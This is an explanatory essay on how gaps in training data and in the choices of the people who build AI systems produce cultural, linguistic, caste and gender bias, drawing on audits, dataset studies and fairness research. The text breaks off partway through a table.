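# How leaving out cultures, languages and women's perspectives biases AI systems

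## What it means to leave a perspective out of an AI system

AI systems learn from text, images and human judgements. People in a few countries supply a large share of all three, but people almost everywhere use the systems. Researchers who study cultural, linguistic and gender bias in AI examine whether this mismatch distorts what the systems produce and, if so, how.

*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), an audit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, gives one example. The auditor asked the chatbots Grok, Gemini and Claude to polish an email that introduced its writer as Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher. Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, and many use the word as a chosen political identity. Gemini kept the surname but dropped the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word for one person and deleted it for another, while Grok mostly left it in. Grok did worse when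 asked to name a person doing manual scavenging, which means removing human waste by hand and is illegal in India. It gave a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. When asked to name "the most intelligent engineer in the office", all three chatbots gave surnames from dominant castes.

The audit reports no counts, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. Two more systematic tests found similar bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that hint at a person's group without naming it and whose text does not contain the answer. On a score where zero means no lean towards the stereotype, models with freely downloadable weights averaged 0.60 for caste, their worst result on any trait. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text contained the answer, the downloadable models' caste scores fell to 0.14 or below, so the stereotype matters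 mostly when a model has to guess. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), a study of matchmaking, versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama rated same-caste couples higher and Dalit partners lower, even when instructed to ignore caste.

Indian writing mentions caste very often, so these models' training data almost certainly included text that mentions it. Looking at each stage of building a model makes it easier to see what might have been missing.

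### How a model is made, and where a group can drop out

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, taken mostly from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that this archive is not a random sample of the internet. It grew from a list of starting addresses that contributors compiled in 2008, and it favours wikis, news sites and blogs. An active minority of people writes most of the internet, and they come disproportionately from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. Communities that communicate mostly by speech or in private messaging groups leave little text for a crawler to find.

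Developers then filter the text, which can remove a group's writing even if it made it into the crawl. One widely used method starts with a small language model trained only on Wikipedia. Developers run every crawled document through it, measure how poorly the model predicts the wording, and discard documents that score above a threshold. This keeps encyclopaedia-like prose but tends to remove minority dialects and many low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak them. Software often fails to identify such languages correctly. Ziems and colleagues also cite evidence that filters of this kind favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. People chose Wikipedia as the standard, which is one reason it is hard to separate "the data" from "the people in charge" as causes of bias.

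Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then collect preference data by recording which of two answers a person liked better. They often use this data to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human rater, and adjust the assistant towards higher scores. Very few annotators, the people who label data or rate answers, may be involved. Peking University built one widely used safety dataset with 28 of them. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, drew more than 13,000 contributors working in 35 languages, but 89.1 per cent of its annotators were men and their median age was 26. Some developers replace part of this work with a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to grade its own answers. Whoever writes the list then chooses the values instead of the raters. Even where humans do the rating,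 managers and clients usually decide what counts as a good answer, so having varied annotators does not by itself bring in varied values.

Designers shape all of these steps by picking the sources, the filters and the goals. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, argue that a field whose North American doctoral programmes were then more than three-quarters male will overlook problems that other people would have foreseen. Their paper collects cases in which wider experience might have helped, but it does not test whether it would have.

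The next stage is evaluation, when developers and outsiders run the model through sets of test questions. If no test mentions a group, evaluation cannot show where the model fails that group. Kuhlman and colleagues reviewed 57 fairness experiments from two 2019 conferences and found that 44 concerned race or gender, mostly using American datasets. Caste was not among the traits they listed. The last stage is deployment, when company policies and public law determine what a model may do and who must check it. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, India has no binding requirement to audit AI systems for caste bias.

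### Bias, error and harm

Bias, in the sense used here, is a systematic skew in a system's output for or against the same group. Random errors, by contrast, scatter across users and tend to cancel out. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested for such bias by swapping the names of people, countries and companies in otherwise controlled text. Across 1.9 billion data points, models preferred Western and wealthier countries to those of the Global South. The preference remained when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian, and a pattern this consistent across so many trials is not random error.

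For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, one common measure is the gap in favourable outcomes between two groups:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

Here Ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable decision and A for membership of the group. If a hiring tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the gap is 0.10. Kuhlman and colleagues warn that a gap of zero can still mislead. Hospital records may show equal treatment rates for two groups of patients without recording that doctors trust one group less with pain medication.

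In a matched-pair audit, the tester gives the system two inputs that differ only in a group cue, such as a surname, so any difference in the output must come from that cue. The caste audit came close to this design. Gemini described a successful entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble as the founder of a sustainable packaging company that created openings for marginalised women. With the surname Sharma, it produced Meena Sharma, who ran a venture-backed health-technology firm. But the first name changed along with the surname, and one story per name is too few to distinguish a pattern from ordinary variation between answers.

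Researchers distinguish several kinds of harm that can follow from a skew. Allocative harm means that a group gets fewer jobs, loans or services because of a system's output. Representational harm means that the system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not anything material is at stake. Gemini's deletion of "Dalit" is an example. A system can also serve some groups less well. Ziems and colleagues list studies in which models translate, classify and answer questions less well for speakers of non-standard dialects. These harms can overlap, since a worker whose assistant understands her poorly may earn less. But each needs separate evidence, because a stereotyped story about an entrepreneur does not establish that anyone lost an investment.

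### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Researchers cannot measure a person's culture directly from a dataset, so they use stand-ins such as language or country. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and recorded the stand-in each one used. Language and country are convenient because web text is easy to sort by language, and the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries, provides national averages that researchers can compare with a model's answers. Such comparisons are the usual way to measure cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match the values common in a society. Chakraborty and colleagues see a drawback in this convenience, because few datasets draw on what social scientists have learned about culture.

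A national average hides differences within a country. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of culturally situated tests, uses country as a stand-in for culture but acknowledges that culture also varies by class, gender, religion and ethnicity. A model could match the average Indian survey answer perfectly and still show caste bias by associating Dalit surnames with degrading work. The average also combines women's and men's answers, so a model might match a country's average view on who should get scarce jobs but differ widely from what women there think.

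Language is also an imperfect proxy for culture, because countries with different cultures can share a language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of naming a country. It could not do this for Nigeria, where English is both the official language and the language of the values survey. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared models' answers to the same everyday requests for advice in six languages, including Hindi and Swahili, and found that the choice of language changed the cultural context of the reply. Someone in Lagos who writes in English may therefore get advice suited to somewhere else, and a test that uses only English would reveal little about the advice a Swahili speaker receives.

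### Early findings

The modern evidence on gender began with word embeddings, which predate today's chatbots. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words around it in text. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and the differences between vectors capture relationships, so that *man* − *woman* ≈ *king* − *queen*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a public embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The same arithmetic also gave *man* − *woman* ≈ *computer programmer* − *homemaker*. They generated further analogies for the pair *she*–*he* and had ten crowd workers judge each one. At least half saw a gender stereotype in pairs such as nurse–surgeon.

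Simple word counts do not explain this result. "Male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume, yet the vector for *nurse* lies closer to the female words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single direction in the space captured much of the gender difference. They could reduce the stereotypes by removing that component from words that should be neutral, with little loss on standard tests. The text produced skewed associations for women even though professional journalists wrote much of it and news reports mention women all the time.

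Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), extended the finding to general web text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how readily they pair words. Their version measures the closeness of word vectors instead of people's responses, and it reproduced a range of known human biases. They also compared the distance between female names and occupations with official US employment figures, as *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts. That comparison raised the lasting question of whether an association that matches the labour market shows prejudice in the model or accurately reflects a prejudiced world.

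Research on face analysis brought the issue to public attention. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing test set and 86.2 per cent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

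| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall figures look tolerable but hide how unevenly the errors were distributed. Averages by sex or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits involved darker-skinned women, even though those portraits were of consistently good quality, so poor photographs do not explain the pattern.

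Later work, including *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of current image generators, traces the failure partly to unbalanced training data. That is plausible, but *Gender Shades* could not show it because none of the companies disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that the training data lacked.

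Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the services and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Errors on darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, still misclassified the gender of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent of these women. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment moved the three companies to act, though without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, their own progress is unknown. In 2021, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* reported much higher accuracy for darker-skinned women from Amazon and Microsoft on the same portraits. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company still withdrew gender detection from new customers in June 2022, partly because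 of the risk of stereotyping and discrimination, which better accuracy had not removed.

The landmark study of languages, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorted the world's languages by how much labelled and unlabelled text researchers had for each. A handful had plenty. The great majority had almost none, so they were excluded in the most literal sense, unlike women in the news.

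### Three views of the cause

One view is that AI systems serve some groups badly mainly because they have learned from too little material by and about them. A rival view is that the main cause is the narrow set of people who choose the data, instruct the annotators, design the tests and write the rules. Sceptics argue that exclusion explains less than proponents of either view claim, because some measured biases come from flawed tests, some reflect the world accurately, and some shrink as models improve.

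Each view can explain Rohan Kamble's email. The training text may have included too few professional biographies in which people call themselves Dalit, or perhaps nobody at the company thought to check. Or the system may remove personal labels of every kind, including "Catholic" and "Texan", when asked to polish text. The auditor did not test this.

The views lead to different predictions, at least some of which can be tested against evidence. Does adding data from a missing group remove the skew on its own, or must the annotators and designers change too? Do tests of a model's cultural values measure anything stable? Do current models still favour men, or do they now favour women in some decisions? Do gaps between languages close as models improve? Do AI systems change when excluded people gain a say in building and governing them? Answering all these questions would still not settle whose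 norms a model should follow where cultures disagree.

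## The view that missing data is the main cause

A language model learns from text, so the simplest explanation for its biases is that the text is skewed. On this view, a model can favour some groups even if nobody at the company that built it was prejudiced or careless. It does worst on the languages and cultures that appear least in its training data, and the remedy is to add more text in those languages and about those cultures.

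### How unevenly the web covers languages

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted the number of web addresses in each language against its number of speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages of wealthy countries have plenty, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have few for their size, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

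Each language's share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or web pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives the share of websites in each language. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, estimates the share of web pages. Both sets of figures below are percentages from April 2026.

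| Language | Websites (W3Techs) | Pages, whole web (OBDILCI) | Pages, million most-visited sites (OBDILCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.6 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| German | 6.0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 19.0 | 2.8 |
| Arabic | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Hindi | not listed | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Bengali | not listed | 1.5 | 0.3 |

German has well over 100 million speakers and Hindi around 600 million. Hindi does not appear in the W3Techs list, which goes down to 0.1 per cent. Hindi overtakes German in the estimate for the whole web, but German still has more than twice as many pages per speaker. Among the most-visited sites, German leads by about nine to one, although OBDILCI warns that the ranking of those sites favours European languages. German is therefore overrepresented online relative to its number of speakers, though it is uncertain by how much.

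Training depends on the text that crawlers collect, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Gujarati, which has about 65 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127 per cent of the pages in a 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated and only partly checked tally. Such scarcity is the usual explanation for models' weak performance in languages like Gujarati. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) links this scarcity to a share of AI users about 20 per cent lower than would otherwise be expected.

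Counting data by language also hides gaps between countries that share a language. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a cleaned-up English portion of Common Crawl that Google built in 2019 and used to train its T5 models. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 per cent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a crude guide to who wrote a page, because many sites in poorer countries rent server space abroad. Still, this is unlikely to explain why the United States had several thousand times as many pages as Nigeria.

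The same study has some of the most direct evidence that a model's bias reflects its training text. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a model built on T5, each requiring a choice between people of two ethnicities. One was whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model's answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4 itself, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap shrank from 7.5 points to 4.5 in articles from the *New York Times* and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A corpus with more Al Jazeera in it might therefore have produced a less biased model. But Dodge and colleagues did not train such a model, and they point out that they have shown only a correlation.

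### Why a small group can get a bad answer

A small calculation shows how an imbalance in data can turn into a much larger imbalance in error. Suppose a model has to learn whether a wedding guest should give money. In group A, which supplies 95 per cent of the data, the right answer is 0 (no). In group B, which supplies 5 per cent, it is 1 (yes). The model has a single adjustable number, θ, that must serve both groups, and training minimises the average squared error:

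L(θ) = 0.95θ² + 0.05(1 − θ)²

The slope of this curve is 2θ − 0.1, which equals zero at θ = 0.05. The squared error is then 0.05² = 0.0025 for group A and 0.95² = 0.9025 for group B. Group B's error is 361 times as large as group A's, although group A has only 19 times as much data. Minimizing the average error produces this gap without anyone programming the model to favor group A, because group A makes up most of the data.

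Collecting more text in the same proportions does not help, because θ stays at 0.05 whether there are a thousand examples or a trillion. Changing the proportions reduces the error for group B but increases it for group A. With equal amounts of data from each group, θ rises to 0.5 and both groups have an error of 0.25.

This conflict exists only because one number has to serve both groups. If the model can tell them apart, it can learn a separate value for each:

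L(θ_A, θ_B) = 0.95θ_A² + 0.05(1 − θ_B)²

The minimum is now at θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1, where both errors are zero. The remaining problem is scarcity, because real examples are noisy. The expected squared error of an average over n examples is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² = 1 and the model is trained on 95 examples from group A and five from group B, the expected error is about 0.01 for group A and 0.2 for group B. With 100,000 examples in the same proportions, the errors fall to about 0.00001 and 0.0002. Group B's error is still 19 times as large, but the difference is too small to notice.

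The most hopeful part of the missing-data view is that adding text from a missing group should improve a large language model's answers for that group without making them worse for anyone else. These models have billions of parameters and many clues to which group a person belongs to, such as the language of a prompt, a surname or the name of a city, so they should usually be able to keep what they learn about different groups separate.

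The conflict returns when a prompt contains no clue about the user's group. Someone who asks in English for wedding advice without mentioning a country will probably get the majority's answer. Chatbots make this worse because they tend to give the most likely reply, so an answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right may never appear. Adding more text from group B does little for this user unless it changes the overall proportions. This is consistent with experiments, covered later, in which models have the relevant knowledge but do not use it by default.

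### What filters take out

Some text is missing because developers deleted it. To make C4, Google removed every document that contained a word on a list of "dirty" or "naughty" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Removing these documents cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31 per cent fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

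The rule affected some groups far more than others. Among identity terms, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues also used software that estimates a document's dialect from patterns in American tweets. Based on these estimates, the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English.

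The documents left after filtering were 97.8 per cent White-aligned English and 0.07 per cent African American English. Based on the removal rates, African American English made up only around 0.1 per cent of the documents before filtering. The filter made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from the crawl, or from software that fails to recognise the dialect in ordinary web pages.

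C4 is now an old example, and developers have since added filters that score a whole document instead of searching for single words. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American writing and found that newer open corpora still often contain too little of the dialect and misrepresent it.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked instead at who had written the text. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and recorded how the owners described their interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten common filters over a page from each site. A set of rules from the developers of Gopher, an earlier language model, removed 47 per cent of pages from sites in a group they labelled "fashion, women" but only 19 per cent from sites about law. Jewellery designers lost 42 per cent of their pages and counsellors 16 per cent.

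The "fashion, women" figure seems to reflect the type of page being filtered rather than a bias against women. When Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages in heavily filtered groups, they found lists of products whose original content was probably mostly pictures. Regional differences under the same rules were small, from 26 per cent of pages in Northern Europe to 31 per cent in Eastern Asia. Filters that check whether a page is in English had a larger regional effect, because they treat each page as having one language and can discard English writing from countries where people mix languages.

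The most recent evidence on gender comes from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. One of these, the word list from C4, flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences about women and 47.3 per cent of those about men. It flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences about transgender people, against 48.5 per cent for people described as cisgender (not transgender). It also flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences about Central Americans.

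The comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the list removes 61 per cent of the flagged sentences about women, not 61 per cent of everything written about them. Among flagged sentences, sexual vocabulary was the reason more often for those about women than for those about men. The 99.3 per cent may likewise mean only that the other filters rarely flagged sentences about Central Americans. Two of them, which use trained classifiers, flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent of the same sentences.

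Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, which suggests that the filters delete a lot of harmless text. But there were just two students, they agreed only moderately, and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

These audits show what filters remove, but none of them compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text to measure how much bias the deletions cause.

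### When the language itself causes the error

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models working in Arabic do not do best on the words they have seen most often, contrary to what we would expect if scarce data were the only problem. They compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods, drinks, sports clubs and religious sites from Arab and Western culture, each in Arabic and English. They then placed the names in matching passages in the two languages and asked models to pick them out.

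Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, scored as follows on three types of name, in per cent.

| Type of name | Arabic text: Arab names | Arabic text: Western names | English text: Arab names | English text: Western names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's first names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |

The model was worse at finding Arab places and Arab women's names in Arabic than in English, and in Arabic it did better with Western places and Western women's names. In each language, it did about equally well with Arab and Western men's names (75.5 and 76.2 per cent in Arabic). It was much worse at finding Arab women's names than men's.

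Naous and Xu tested whether scarcity explained the failures by counting how often each name appears in a large public web corpus, which stood in for the developers' unpublished training data. Models did badly on some names that appear fewer than ten times, as the missing-data view predicts. They did best on names that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy fell again for names that appear more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

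This is because many common Arab names are also ordinary words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference. Western names are spelled by sound in Arabic and seldom have a second meaning. Among the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models found barely 70 per cent of those with a double meaning, but close to 90 per cent of most others. Persian and Urdu add to the confusion because they share the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, looks like the Persian word for "weight".

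The way software cuts text into tokens makes the problem worse. Tokenisers usually give a frequent word its own token, so the dish and the adjective enter the model as the same unit. Models did worst on names that consisted of a single token, and accuracy dropped sharply in models with very large Arabic vocabularies. One token has to serve two meanings, much as one θ had to serve two groups in the worked example, but a model can also use the surrounding words to tell the meanings apart. Larger models did this more successfully.

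This seriously complicates the missing-data view. Adding ordinary Arabic text would help with rare names, but it would also supply more uses of *makloube* as an adjective. Naous and Xu recommend better tokenisation instead. Their test shows that a gap can look like a preference for Western culture when it is partly caused by spelling. The test covers only the recognition of names in one language, so it does not show that double meanings cause stereotypes or skewed values.

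### Where cultural content drops out of training

Most research on missing data examines the web, but a chatbot also learns from the much smaller datasets used in post-training. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) tracked cultural content through both kinds of data. The team, from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, used one of the company's models to label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. The model recorded each sample's subject area, the place it discussed, the user's task, if any, and whether the content was cultural. A separate program identified the language. "Cultural" covered facts about customs, social and political values, behaviour in particular situations, stereotypes, and looser references such as a local holiday or currency. The results for the seven main datasets were as follows.

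| Dataset | What it is for | Samples labelled | Cultural share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Worked examples of instructions | 1.51 million | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment, using AI ratings of answers | 61,900 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning practice | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya | Worked examples from an international community | 134,000 | 68.0 |
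| PRISM | Alignment, using ratings from an international group | 8,010 | 50.3 |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 23.9 |

Sahu and colleagues conclude that cultural content declines as training proceeds, largely because developers now concentrate on mathematics and code. Very few maths problems have any cultural content, and mathematics rises from less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining sample to 42 per cent of the instruction data and 89 per cent of the reasoning data.

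The subject mix is only part of the explanation. If each subject had the same cultural share in the instruction data as in the pretraining sample, the overall cultural share would be about 35 per cent. The actual share is 12 per cent, because the cultural share also falls within subjects. In the arts and humanities, it falls from 88 per cent in the pretraining sample to 49 per cent in the instruction data and 36 per cent in the alignment data.

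Some of that further fall may come from how the data was labelled. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the user's side of each exchange for the later stages, and a one-line request has less room for a cultural reference than a web page. Short prompts can still be rich in cultural content, as Aya and PRISM show, but both datasets were designed to collect it.

Sampling also affects the figures. The pretraining sample had 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 from each of the other languages, so the 65 per cent describes a selection with far less English than a real training corpus. The team also excluded parts of the instruction data that deal with code and software tools, so the true share in that data is probably below 12 per cent.

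People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Three human annotators reached 0.32 on English samples, 0.24 on French and 0.57 on Korean. The model's agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Such labels are too rough to support fine comparisons, but their roughness is very unlikely to explain a drop from 65 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

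Cultural content also falls less steadily than the word "funnel" suggests. It makes up 17.9 per cent of the alignment data, against 12.1 per cent of the instruction data, probably because only 4 per cent of the alignment data is mathematics. Sahu and colleagues write that the alignment data has even less cultural content than the instruction data, but this is true only of the number of samples, because the alignment set is small. The evidence therefore does not show a decline at every stage, but it does support the narrower claim that datasets full of technical problems contain little culture.

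Adding languages does not fix this. As each dataset gained languages, the number of places represented in it kept rising, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off. One reason is that some of the added text is translated, and translating an algebra problem into Swahili does not make it cultural.

Data in a single language also covers that language's speakers unevenly. Among cultural samples in Spanish with a known location, 31.5 per cent concerned Spain and 13.5 per cent Mexico, which has more than twice as many people. Only one African and one South American country were among the top 50 places in the pretraining sample. This is partly because documents were sampled evenly across languages, so Spanish, which most of South America shares, got no more documents than a language with a single small home country.

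Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. In the first, they trained the finished model further on the 15 per cent of a translated instruction dataset that carried a cultural label. In the second, they trained the pretrained model on the whole dataset, with the labels added as markers between the prompt and the answer. They randomly left out many of the markers so that the model would learn to supply them itself. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with the finished model for the first remedy and with the same training without markers for the second.

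| Test | What it measures | Extra cultural data | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging etiquette in different countries | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| BLEnD | Knowledge of everyday life in different cultures | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge in many languages | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in many languages | −5.0 | 0.0 |

Training on a selection of data with more cultural content barely helped and made the model worse at mathematics. The markers worked much better even though they added no new examples. They may have helped the model tell groups apart, as separate values of θ did in the worked example. But the cultural label may not have caused the gain, because the markers also gave the subject, task, place and language, and the team did not report the effect of each separately. The results also come from one small model.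 Even with markers, it scored 47.3 per cent on the stereotype test, while the finished Tiny Aya, which had more and better training data, scored 67.0.

The markers improved the model's judgement of etiquette with the same data, so some of what it needed was already there, despite the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". However, neither remedy raised the model's score on BLEnD, which tests for facts about daily life, and neither added any facts that the original data lacked. Sahu and colleagues do not know how much cultural text a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining it later forgets.

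## The view that the main cause is who makes the decisions

Almost every gap described so far resulted from somebody's decision. Google's developers chose the word list that removed so much African American English from C4. Other developers chose Wikipedia as the standard of good prose, or filled post-training datasets with mathematics. People who blame the decision-makers therefore see missing data as a symptom. A small group chooses what to collect, which categories exist, what counts as harm and what to test, and it tends to overlook problems its members have never had.

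*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) retells a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*. An Apple employee was working on how well the voice assistant Siri understood Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. He asked his boss about African American English, and the boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it illustrates the argument. Speakers of African American English are easy to find in the United States, so a shortage of speakers would not explain any lack of recordings of them.

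The argument is that decisions matter more than the supply of data, and that people's backgrounds affect what they decide. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### How decisions produce gaps in the data

*The Power Chapter* of *Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) gives an example from the United States, where Black women were more than three times as likely as white women to die of causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. Black women's health groups had campaigned on the problem for decades. Yet in 2018 the country still had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth because the authorities had not chosen to collect the data, even though the country had long tracked hip replacements and heart attacks.

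Sometimes an institution has too much data about a group. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to predict which children are at risk of abuse. For poor families, the model can draw on records from welfare services, addiction programmes and public health insurance. Wealthier parents use private services, which leave far fewer records, so the model flags poor parents too often. The county chose to build its model on records of public services. The imbalance could also be described as a shortage of data about rich families, but few people would support correcting it by seizing wealthy parents' therapy notes.

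A lender's choices can also distort the data it later learns from. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes Indian women who borrowed in the names of male relatives because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. The women repaid the loans, but under men's names. A model trained on those records would learn too little about how reliably women repay, and adding more records of the same kind would repeat the error.

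When developers add data from a missing group, someone still has to choose which data to use. Police stations in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service based on a Western system retrained on photographs of Indian film stars. The photographs added Indian faces to the training data, but the stars were overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

### Fairness methods designed for the United States

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who worked with marginalised communities in India. They also reviewed 138 papers presented at a leading AI fairness conference in 2019 and 2020, and found only one that engaged substantially with a non-Western setting.

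Standard fairness methods assume that each record belongs to one person and that the auditor knows that person's group. In India, women often borrow phones, and men often answer household surveys on women's behalf. A made-up example shows what this does to the gap in favourable outcomes, the measure introduced earlier. Suppose that lending software approves 30 per cent of applicants whose phone data reflects a man's activity and 20 per cent of those whose data reflects a woman's. If 40 per cent of the records labelled as women's actually reflect a man's activity, the apparent approval rate for women is:

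0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%

The auditor would find a gap of six percentage points instead of ten, and collecting a million more records in the same way would not change that.

Other tools fail for similar reasons. Because of past segregation, American researchers can often use a postcode as a rough guide to race, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Matched-pair audits need names that signal a group, and India has no large public dataset of names like the one from the US census. Software built on the assumption that families live together may treat a household of Hijras, a marginalised intersex or transgender community, as fraudulent.

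The definition of fairness may not fit India either. One popular measure, equal opportunity, requires that qualified candidates from every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. India's constitution provides for "reservations", quotas that set aside places for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups. A quota can put a Dalit applicant ahead of someone with a higher exam score. An auditor who judged qualification by exam scores could therefore flag a system as biased for following Indian law.

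Nearly all the interviewees said that AI developers, including Indian ones, were remote from the communities they served. One legal researcher said that white technology workers do not understand caste well enough to spot obvious harms, and that Brahmins (members of a dominant caste) in Silicon Valley do not question the hierarchy they grew up in. The interviewees had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for 10 to 30 years, so they were better placed to describe harm than to explain why engineers made particular choices. The study identifies plausible ways for systems to fail but does not measure how often they do.

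### Research that does not say who is harmed

Researchers who study bias also decide what counts as harm. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology, published up to May 2020, and compared the harms that motivated each paper with the harms its methods were meant to measure or reduce. The table leaves out 20 surveys and general frameworks and counts some papers more than once.

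| Concern | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers measuring or reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
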